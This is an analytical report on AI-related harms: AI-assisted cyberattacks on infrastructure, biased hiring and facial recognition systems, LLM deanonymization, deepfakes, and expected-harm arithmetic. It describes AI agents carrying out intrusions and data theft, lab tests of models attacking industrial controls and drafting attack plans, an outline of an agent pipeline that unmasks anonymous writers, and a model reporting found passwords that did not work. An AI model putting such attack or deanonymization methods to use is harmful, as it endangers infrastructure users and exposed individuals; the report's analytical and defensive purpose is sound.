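
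Damage at one site can spread because these systems depend on each other. Water companies need electricity for their pumps. Hospitals need water for dialysis and for cleaning instruments, and their backup generators need fuel, which filling stations cannot pump without electricity. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* that even limited incidents can cascade across connected systems.

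The length of a blackout can matter more than the number of people it affects at first. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can get through a two-day blackout fairly safely, but it may have to move its patients if the power is still out on the fourth day. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, some of them for days. Gas facilities that lost electricity could not supply power stations, water systems failed across the state, and health officials later attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Hackers who wanted a similar result would have to keep the power off for days while engineers worked to restore it.

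### What earlier attacks cost

Four of the best-known attacks happened without any known help from AI.

| Attack | What happened | Extent or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Hackers switched off substations | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destructive software aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate |
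| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | An American fuel company shut its pipeline after ransomware hit its office systems | A shutdown of about five days and a ransom of about $4.4 million |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Ransomware stopped a company that processes American medical claims | About $3 billion for its owner, UnitedHealth |

Only the attackers in Ukraine took control of industrial equipment. They or their associates attacked again a year later and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Colonial's pipeline still worked, but the company closed it as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States. Change Healthcare had no industrial equipment to damage, but the attack on it left hospitals and pharmacies struggling to get paid. An attacker can therefore stop an essential service without knowing anything about industrial equipment, and AI has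 so far helped most with these simpler break-ins.

Attacks on equipment have continued. Newsday describes a 2024 attack on a Danish water utility that left some houses without water, and coordinated attacks in December 2025 on Polish plants that supply heat to almost 500,000 customers. The Polish attacks caused no blackout, and Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) calls them a near miss. In the United States, Hammer writes, no cyberattack has blacked out the grid or sent contaminated water to any tap.

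No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a regional blackout lasting days, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of such an attack were the same every year, eleven years without one since the first Ukrainian blackout would rule out only a yearly chance above about 24%, at 95% confidence. The record may also partly reflect decisions by hostile states to wait. Chris Butera of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, said in ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* that groups affiliated with Beijing are embedding themselves in infrastructure so that they can disrupt it when they choose.

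### Deaths that nobody sees

Cyberattacks can also kill gradually. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay examined this in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023). They compiled a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals and linked it to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. They compared changes at attacked hospitals with changes at other hospitals over the same weeks.

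Hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week of a ransomware attack. Among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died there, up from about 3 in 100 in normal times. Ransomware killed an estimated 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, or about 7 to 11 a year.

The estimate leaves out patients with other insurance and people who may have died because an ambulance had to take them further. The true number is therefore probably higher, though estimates based on so few deaths are uncertain. Most people who died during an attack would have died anyway, so the victims are as hard to identify as the women rejected by the imaginary hiring filter. The total is close to the figure of 50 in California's SB 53, but the law would not count these deaths as a catastrophe because they came from many incidents.

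### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a handful of decisions. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

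Between December 2025 and February 2026, a second attacker who also sought data used Claude and an OpenAI model to break into nine Mexican government agencies and expose about 400 million tax, patient, electoral and other records, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*. The attacker gave the models tasks and let them work out the steps.

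The same campaign came close to physical equipment. The attacker got into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area, apparently without planning to attack industrial systems. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes how Claude identified a server connected to the control systems as a valuable target, then tried and failed to get in. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls. The firm added that it was not seeing AI-driven disruption of infrastructure in its investigations, and that some public discussion had amplified fear and hype. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so it has little reason to play them down.

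Attacks multiplied in the autumn of 2026, after the release of free tools that let AI agents run much of a break-in. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September. The incidents led to intrusions and disrupted some organisations' operations, but the attackers exploited old weaknesses, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. CISA issued a similar assessment on 30 November, after responding to numerous incidents at government bodies and infrastructure operators. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency as saying that the tools add speed and scale but do not change attackers' methods.

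On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that AI lets the hackers probe systems and steal data faster than people easily could. In November the FBI had said that some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Its examples included the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

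These incidents are good evidence that AI increases intrusion and data theft, and some also interrupted computer services. But evidence of physical disruption is most likely to come from the attacks on American water utilities in July 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports effects in at least 12 states, including lost water pressure and, in some cases, flooding. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that hackers hit more than 30 systems in Minnesota in two days, and that the town of Braham asked residents to use less water after its plant went offline. Utilities elsewhere switched to manual operation and kept the water running.

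It is unclear whether AI has played a part in recent attacks on critical infrastructure. On 17 August 2026 the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS reported that there was no evidence it had (*自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报*). Two days later five American agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) that unnamed attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. They judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. Hackers also shut down a small British power generator for four days that summer (*Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, The Irish Times, 2026), but officials have not said publicly that they used AI.

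The public evidence up to early December 2026 contains no confirmed case of an AI-enabled attack physically disrupting critical infrastructure. Such an attack may already have happened without being confirmed, because investigators often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code, and utilities seldom publish what they find.

### What models can do in tests

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Two months later the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and distinguished between finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear, but it was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting them. On that trend, models would have reached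 the same level by about November 2026, so the jump mostly meant that defenders had less time to prepare.

For a water company, whether a model can reach the machinery matters more than software flaws. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report, describes how the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested this in an isolated laboratory built to resemble a factory. Two leading models achieved their goals in all eight scenarios, and in one they went from the edge of the network to acting inside the industrial zone in just over 16 minutes. They also moved a robotic arm. A person had to approve every exploit and every physical action, and some defences delayed or blocked the models. In one test, a local control setting stopped them from starting a motor remotely.

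In a larger test on paper, Frenos asked ten models for complete plans to attack simulated water and power systems, making 2,520 attempts in all. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best open-weight model did so in 36.2%. "Workable" overstates the quality of the plans, which sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

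Booz Allen and Frenos both sell security services, and neither attacked a working plant that staff were defending. The laboratory result is still a serious warning, because attacking a utility used to require specialist knowledge of industrial equipment that ordinary criminals lacked, and models can now supply much of it. The gap in the Frenos results suggests that defenders with the best commercial models have a lead over attackers who depend on open ones, though that lead is only about six months if Stephen Casper is right about how far open models trail.

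### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In June 2024 American cyber officials thought AI gave defenders a clear advantage, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024). A good argument for this view is that a software maker can use AI to find a flaw and then fix it for every customer, whereas an attacker has to find one that is still open. Anthropic applied this idea in Project Glasswing, giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before rivals' models caught up. OpenAI released a similar model to approved security professionals in August 2026. The Straits Times reports that the model found unknown flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, and that Google fixed them.

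Industrial controllers are close to the worst case for defenders, while browsers are close to the best because they can update themselves. A plant may run the same equipment for decades, and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing fixes. Installing a fix can mean stopping the process, and Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace points out in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) that some systems "cannot simply be switched off". The weaknesses that attackers used against water utilities in July had been known for years, according to Chris Inglis, a former American national cyber director quoted by CBINEWS. Using a model to find more flaws does little for a utility that hasn't dealt with the ones already known.

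Small utilities are also short of staff. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, chief executive of the security firm iCounter, describes a water utility whose one IT person covers everything from email to the treatment plant. Hammer notes that the Environmental Protection Agency found violations of basic security requirements at over 70% of the water systems it inspected from September 2023. The agency had tried to add requirements during the Biden administration but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

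Such utilities used to be fairly safe because skilled hackers had more worthwhile uses for their time. America has about 50,000 community water systems. Suppose 500 of them are badly exposed. A team of people that needed a week for each would take almost ten years to attack them all. Software that needed three hours for each and worked on ten at a time would take about six days.

Faster detection would only partly help. Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour. He would remove connections and features that people don't need for their jobs, so that attackers have less to reach. This is attractive for infrastructure because the security of a pump with no outside connection doesn't depend on its owner keeping up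 with AI. But Hammer notes that remote access lets two people run a plant that used to need six, so a town that disconnects its plant may have to pay for four more workers.

For at least several years, AI will probably help defenders more than attackers where software is widely used and updates automatically, but help attackers more at small utilities and underfunded hospitals. Governments can change that balance. The FAS booklet calls for speeding up defensive uses of AI and restricting access to high-risk capabilities, but a water company with one IT person would also need somebody to install and run the new defences.

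### A catastrophe or a rising series of losses

Most of the evidence points to more frequent attacks of moderate size. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that about three quarters were probably linked to states. The NCSC now expects repeated AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Worldwide, Dragos counted 49% more ransomware groups targeting industrial organisations in 2025 than in 2024, and the 2025 attacks affected 3,300 organisations. None of the four attacks in the table reached the MIT survey's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe, though NotPetya and Change Healthcare would both count as "severe" on its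 scale.

A few very large attacks could still account for much of the expected harm. Suppose that 200 small attacks a year cost $20 million each, or $4 billion in total. Suppose also that a grid attack costing $200 billion has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $2 billion. If AI triples both the number of small attacks and the chance of the large one, the small attacks still cost twice as much as the expected loss from the large one. But if AI instead makes the large attack ten times as likely, its expected loss rises to $20 billion, compared with $12 billion for the small attacks. Current evidence shows that AI is increasing the number of small attacks, but there is no comparable evidence on how it affects the chance of a large one.

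AI could most plausibly turn moderate attacks into a catastrophe by letting a small group carry out many of them at once. Minnesota's utilities coped in July partly because only some of them lost control of their equipment, and state and federal agencies could help. If the same attackers had disabled 300 plants in one night, along with the power companies that supply them, there would have been too few specialists to help them all. Manual operation would help for a while, but it needs staff who know how to do it and can work in shifts for weeks.

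A hostile state would have the best chance of causing a long blackout, but also the most to fear from retaliation. It would gain the least from AI because it already employs specialists. Criminals and loosely controlled groups would gain more, but criminals who want ransoms have little reason to destroy the equipment their victims need to earn money. A long, deliberate blackout is therefore most likely to happen during a war or to be caused by a group that wants damage for its own sake.

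Policymakers should treat AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure mainly as a growing series of moderate losses, with a small and poorly measured chance of a catastrophe. These attacks are therefore a weaker reason than pandemics to put catastrophic misuse first. Policymakers could judge whether the catastrophic risk is growing better from the number of sites attackers can disrupt at once, and how long each takes to recover, than from the number of break-ins.

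## How large the slow harms are and how they build up

Researchers can measure discrimination by an AI model fairly well, because they can show it two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They also have good evidence that AI can identify anonymous writers, but they don't have good evidence of how often people use it to do so. The evidence on trust is the weakest. Surveys show that Americans trust the news much less than they used to, but most of the decline came before the current generation of AI.

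### How software learns to discriminate

Biased data is the simplest cause. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon had trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men.

Bias can also enter through proxies, facts that stand in for sex or race. Many American hospitals used software that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the software treated Black patients as healthier than they were, although it never used race. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues calculated in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients chosen from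 17.7% to 46.5%.

Feedback can make a small bias grow. Suppose two groups each make mistakes in 10% of their benefit claims. An agency checks 200 of every 1,000 claims from the first group and 50 of every 1,000 from the second, so it finds 20 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. A model trained on those counts would rate the first group as four times as risky, and the agency would then check even more of that group's claims.

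### Audits of language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 language models decide which applicants for real American entry-level jobs should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates with the same education and work history, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively White one. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose the White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

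Other audits have produced different results. The University of Washington describes a 2024 study in which three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time, though that figure measures how often they preferred a name, not how strongly. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises an experiment in which five models gave about 361,000 invented CVs scores out of 100. All five gave women higher scores, while most gave Black men lower scores than White men. If an employer had used GPT-3.5 Turbo and interviewed everyone who scored 80 or more, Black men's chances of an interview would have been 1.4 percentage points lower than White men's, and Black women's 1.7 points higher.

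These two large audits found opposite biases in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It favoured women when it scored CVs, but favoured men by 1.92 points when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no answer. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, but the form of the question probably matters too. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tried six ways of asking four models to assess 210 CVs. They found little or no bias from names, but when a model compared two CVs, their order significantly affected which one it chose. The wording of a job advertisement may also change the result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites research in which ChatGPT's assessments followed the gendered language of the advertisements.

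Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect that developers overcorrected for bias in the later stages of training. Such a reversal is still unfair to the people it disadvantages, but it suggests that developers can change the direction of a bias within a year or two.

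These audits don't show that bias in hiring software has disappeared. They mostly varied names, whereas a real CV also contains employment gaps, schools, addresses and hobbies that can act as proxies. They also tested general-purpose models on invented candidates, so they can't show how a commercial screening product treats real ones.

### Small gaps at every stage

Even a small bias can matter if applicants meet it repeatedly. Suppose a company has five hiring stages: a CV filter, an online test, a recorded interview scored by software, a manager's interview and a final panel. At each stage, one group passes at 95% of the rate of everyone else. Its relative pass rate falls to about 81% after four stages (0.95⁴) and about 77% after five, which is below American agencies' 80% rule of thumb, even though each stage on its own is well above it.

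Suppose a hiring process has five stages, and applicants from a disadvantaged group have a 47.5% chance of passing each one, while everyone else has a 50% chance. If 32,000 people from each group applied, about 774 from the disadvantaged group would get job offers, compared with 1,000 from the other group. An auditor who looked at only one stage would have trouble finding the problem. By a standard calculation, the auditor would need data on about 6,300 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in pass rates.

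The example assumes that the same group is at a disadvantage every time, but a later stage might partly make up for an earlier one. An employer with good records can easily check this by comparing the people who applied with the people who got jobs. A vendor that supplies only the CV filter may never learn who was hired, and its filter would pass an audit of that stage alone.

### Mobley v. Workday

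The court in the leading American lawsuit over hiring software has not yet decided whether the software is biased. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that use its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the software relies on proxies such as employment gaps, which can disadvantage some protected groups. Workday denies this and says its technology evaluates only job qualifications.

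In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let people over 40 join the age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 had done so by October 2026. The plaintiffs also want to represent possibly millions of applicants in a class action over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject the class action and dissolve the group of 15,000, arguing that each customer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that a hearing on the class action is due in March and that the court has not ruled on the existing group.

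The plaintiffs' experts say that Black applicants' rejection rates were more than 18 standard deviations from what they would expect without bias, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the gap isn't necessarily large. With a million applicants in each of two groups and pass rates near 50%, a gap of 18 standard deviations would be only 1.3 percentage points, or about 13,000 fewer successful applications. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the software caused the gap, and Workday could defend itself by showing that the two groups had different qualifications.

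### Wrongful arrests

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and lists the people who look most similar. In April 2025 it flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85% match for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed him at work during the sale. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he spent 86 days in custody and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. By June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union had identified at least 15 people whom American police had wrongly arrested since 2019 because of such matches.

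A false facial recognition match can easily lead a witness to make the same mistake. After a match, police often show a witness the matched person's photograph among several others. The software matched that person because they look like the culprit, so the witness may well pick them too. The ACLU points out that the other photographs show people who resemble the matched person, not the culprit, which makes this mistake more likely. The witness's identification then looks like independent evidence, even though it depends on the software's match.

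Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, now counts at least 16 known cases, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because defendants may never learn that police used the software, and an ACLU lawyer says some officers deliberately avoid recording its use. A lawsuit covered in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* alleges thousands of unlawful arrests in one city, though no court has confirmed this.

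Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match are Black, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. But nobody knows how many searches police run or whom they search for, so these cases can't show how much more often the software fails for Black people. Sixteen arrests in seven years is also a small number for a country of over 330 million people. The cases are better evidence of how badly a false match can damage someone's life than of how common false matches are.

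Courts can make police more careful. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

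### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

This kind of harm can spread widely when a government causes it. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having cheated on childcare benefits. It often demanded back everything a family had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake such as a missing signature. Families lost their homes, and some marriages broke up.

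From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score claims and choose which ones to check. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials looked for problems in the high-scoring claims, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that they received no explanation of why a score was high. They therefore had little chance of noticing when an applicant's nationality had raised the score.

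Each family saw only its own letters and could easily think it was the only one. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, but the government did not resign until January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry. The government offered victims at least €30,000 each, and the total cost has run to billions of euros.

The model was only one cause of this harm. Parliament had written a harsh law, the courts upheld the demands for full repayment until 2019, and officials also singled out people with foreign backgrounds without using the model. Nobody has worked out how many families would have escaped harm if the authority had chosen claims at random, so the scandal can't be used to estimate how much harm the software did by itself. It is still strong evidence that automated selection can spread a discriminatory policy across a country.

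### Human bias as the baseline

One objection to this evidence is that people discriminate too. Gao and colleagues took their method from a field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of America's largest companies. Applicants with White names got callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger, but most of the later models had either no significant gap or one below 1.6 points in the other direction. An employer that replaced a biased manager with one of the better models might therefore treat applicants more equally.

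Software is also easier to test and correct than a person. A company can test a model on 24,024 pairs of CVs before using it, which nobody could do with a manager. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the maker of the hospital software on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced the measured bias by 84%. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares language models with a specialised tool called Match Score and argues that employers can hire fairly without losing accuracy.

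This is a strong objection to banning such software but a weaker one to regulating it, because somebody has to do the testing. Adding a person to check the results may not be enough. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates with advice from a simulated AI model. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates. They followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time, according to HR Dive. These people were not hiring for their own company, and may have chosen more fairly than usual when they had no advice, but the result suggests that a human reviewer will often approve a biased recommendation.

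Software can also concentrate bias on the same people. Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten companies, and each has a 50% chance of rejecting her. If ten managers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten companies use the same filter and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 1 in 2. The average rejection rate is the same in both cases, so comparing averages would miss the difference. For somebody looking for work, being rejected by every company is much worse than a few extra rejections.

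### Identifying anonymous writers

People who write under a pseudonym often reveal small facts such as a home town, a former employer or an unusual hobby. A patient investigator could always combine these facts to identify the writer, but the work took hours and was seldom worth it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do it. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of what each user had written.

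The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and usually gave no answer in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying 100,000 accounts would cost at most $400,000, which an intelligence agency could easily afford. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed.

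To study the method more closely, the researchers also built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts clues from a person's posts, such as interests, writing style and places.
2. The system searches a large set of known profiles for the most similar ones.
3. A model compares the best candidates with the clues and picks one.
4. The system estimates how confident it is, and gives no answer if its confidence is too low.

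When tuned so that 99% of its matches were correct, this system linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. An older method without language models linked 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their test profiles were probably easier to identify than average, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They expect fewer correct answers in practice but no more wrong ones, which would still make each answer less reliable. If the agent correctly named only 10% of ordinary users and gave wrong names for 7%, the same share as in the test, about four in ten of its answers would be wrong. An abusive man who used it to look for his ex-wife might find her, or might go to a stranger's home instead.

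AI can also reveal private facts about people whose names are already known. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and using it cost about a hundredth as much as having people do the work. This is much like the earlier example of guessing a pregnancy from posts about food cravings.

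Both studies measure what someone could do. There is no public count of how many writers AI has actually unmasked, and most of them would have no way to find out. The studies' results are still more worrying than a high score on a virology exam, because the task they tested is almost the same as the one that causes the harm. An attacker who has identified a writer doesn't need a laboratory or rare materials to do damage.

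### Doubt about what is real

People are bad at spotting deepfakes. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024) and found that people's average accuracy was about 56%, not clearly better than guessing.

But fakes may cause doubt more often than they deceive. For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 British people versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left more people unsure than deceived, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Warnings about fakes can also cause doubt. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) that such warnings made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos and no better at recognising false ones.

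Politicians can exploit this doubt by calling real evidence fake, a tactic researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal, and some then saw a statement from the politician falsely calling the story misinformation. The false claim raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, and worked better than apologising or staying silent, but it mostly failed when they had seen a video. It didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media.

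It is reassuring that the experiments found no dividend for video, but they took place before convincing AI video became cheap and common. People who have since seen dozens of realistic fakes may more readily believe that a real video is fake. Repeating the experiments now would show whether the dividend has spread to video, and would give much stronger evidence about harm than another survey about trust.

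We can learn very little from trend surveys about AI's role in declining trust. In Gallup's polls, 72% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976, 32% in 2016 and 28% in 2025. So 40 points of the 44-point drop had happened by 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out. In the Reuters Institute's yearly survey of dozens of countries, 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time in 2023, and the figure was the same in 2024 and 2025, while AI images were spreading.

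AI might still have done some damage that better journalism or calmer politics offset. It reached almost every country at about the same time, so researchers have no comparable country without it. The surveys also measure trust in news organisations, and people could keep trusting their newspaper while doubting the videos their friends send. The experiments show that AI fakes can create doubt, but there is no good evidence yet that they have caused a national decline in trust.

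### Which harms have a unit

Many effects of discrimination can be counted, including missed interviews, lost wages, days in jail and wrongly demanded repayments. A court can put a monetary value on most of these. The main obstacle to counting them is getting the records. It is harder to count the people who never applied because they expected a rejection, or to measure the humiliation of being treated as a fraudster.

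Researchers can count the anonymous people a model identifies, but this only partly measures the loss of privacy, because the harm to each person depends on who finds out. A dictatorship might imprison a dissident who is identified, while a restaurant reviewer's employer might never look at the reviewer's posts. Counting each as one person identified would hide that difference.

Surveys measure trust in precise percentages, but there is no agreed unit for the harm done when trust declines. More trust may not always be better. Suppose people used to believe 90% of real videos and 60% of fakes, and now believe 70% of real ones and 30% of fakes. They trust videos less, but the gap between the two rates has grown from 30 points to 40, so they have become better at telling real videos from fakes. Surveys that measure this gap would be more useful than ones that measure only how much people trust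 the news, but they still wouldn't provide the threshold on which the theory of accumulative risk depends.

The MIT-led expert survey had the same problem, because its scale could describe harms to privacy or democracy only in words. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They also suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, although their scale puts it at the same level as 1 million.

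## How to compare a rare catastrophe with a certain slow harm

A minister who divides money between pathogen tests and hiring audits is comparing a catastrophe that may never happen with a harm that happens every day. The usual method is to compare the expected harm of each, found by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The calculation is easy, but the answer can change tenfold depending on an assumption that is very hard to check. Some people also think governments should use a different method entirely.

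### Expected deaths from an epidemic

Suppose AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That increase is the gap between two estimates from the biosecurity experts discussed earlier (0.3% and 1.5%). It is an illustration, not a measurement of today's risk. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, AI would add 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year.

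No actual year would look like this average. A five-year term of government would have about a 94% chance of passing without an extra epidemic, and otherwise at least 100,000 people would die. A government that halved the added risk would therefore usually see no epidemic, but so would a government that did nothing.

### When a few huge epidemics dominate the average

Epidemics that pass the threshold would vary in size. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which an epidemic that has passed a threshold of L deaths kills more than x people with probability (L/x)^α. With a lower α, this probability falls more slowly as x grows, so the distribution has a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the average number of deaths is L, the minimum in the model, plus the sum of the chances of each further death, which is L/(α−1). The total is αL/(α−1).

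With L at 100,000 and α at 1.5, the average epidemic kills 300,000 people, so AI adds 3,600 expected deaths a year. With α at 1.1, the average is 1.1 million and AI adds 13,200. Both values of α are illustrative.

The median death toll is similar in the two cases, at about 159,000 when α is 1.5 and about 188,000 when it is 1.1. Almost all of the difference in the averages comes from very rare events. When α is 1.1, only about 0.6% of epidemics kill more than 10 million people, but they account for 63% of the expected deaths. When α is 1.5, epidemics that large account for 10%. Forecasters could therefore agree about ordinary epidemics and still disagree almost fourfold about expected harm, with few past cases to settle the disagreement.

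The heavier tail also includes impossibly high death tolls. With α at 1.1, about a third of the expected deaths come from tolls above 8 billion, roughly the world's population. Capping the toll at 8 billion reduces the expected deaths from 13,200 to about 9,000 a year. The cap barely changes the result when α is 1.5.

### How many rejections equal a death

We can compare the epidemic with a hypothetical hiring filter that wrongly rejects 60,000 people a year. Dividing the rejections by the expected deaths gives the number of wrongful rejections that would have to be as bad as one death for the two harms to be equally bad.

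| Assumption about epidemics | Average deaths in each | Expected deaths a year | Rejections per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kill exactly 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,200 | 50 |
| Pareto tail, α = 1.5 | 300,000 | 3,600 | about 17 |
| Pareto tail, α = 1.1 | 1,100,000 | 13,200 | about 4.5 |

Someone who thinks a death is as bad as 1,000 wrongful rejections would rank the epidemic first in every row. Someone who thinks a death is only as bad as ten would rank the filter first in the top two rows and the epidemic first in the last. Two people can therefore rank the harms differently even if they disagree only about α, or only about how bad a death is compared with a wrongful rejection.

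The exchange rates are easier to judge in money. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a round figure close to the ones American regulators use, then each wrongful rejection is valued at $200,000 in the first row and $2.2 million in the last. Most rejected applicants would not have got the job anyway, so their average loss is probably much smaller. At $20,000 per rejection, the filter would do $1.2 billion of harm a year, a tenth of the epidemic's $12 billion in the first row. But the average loss could be far higher if the same filter screens the same people everywhere they apply.

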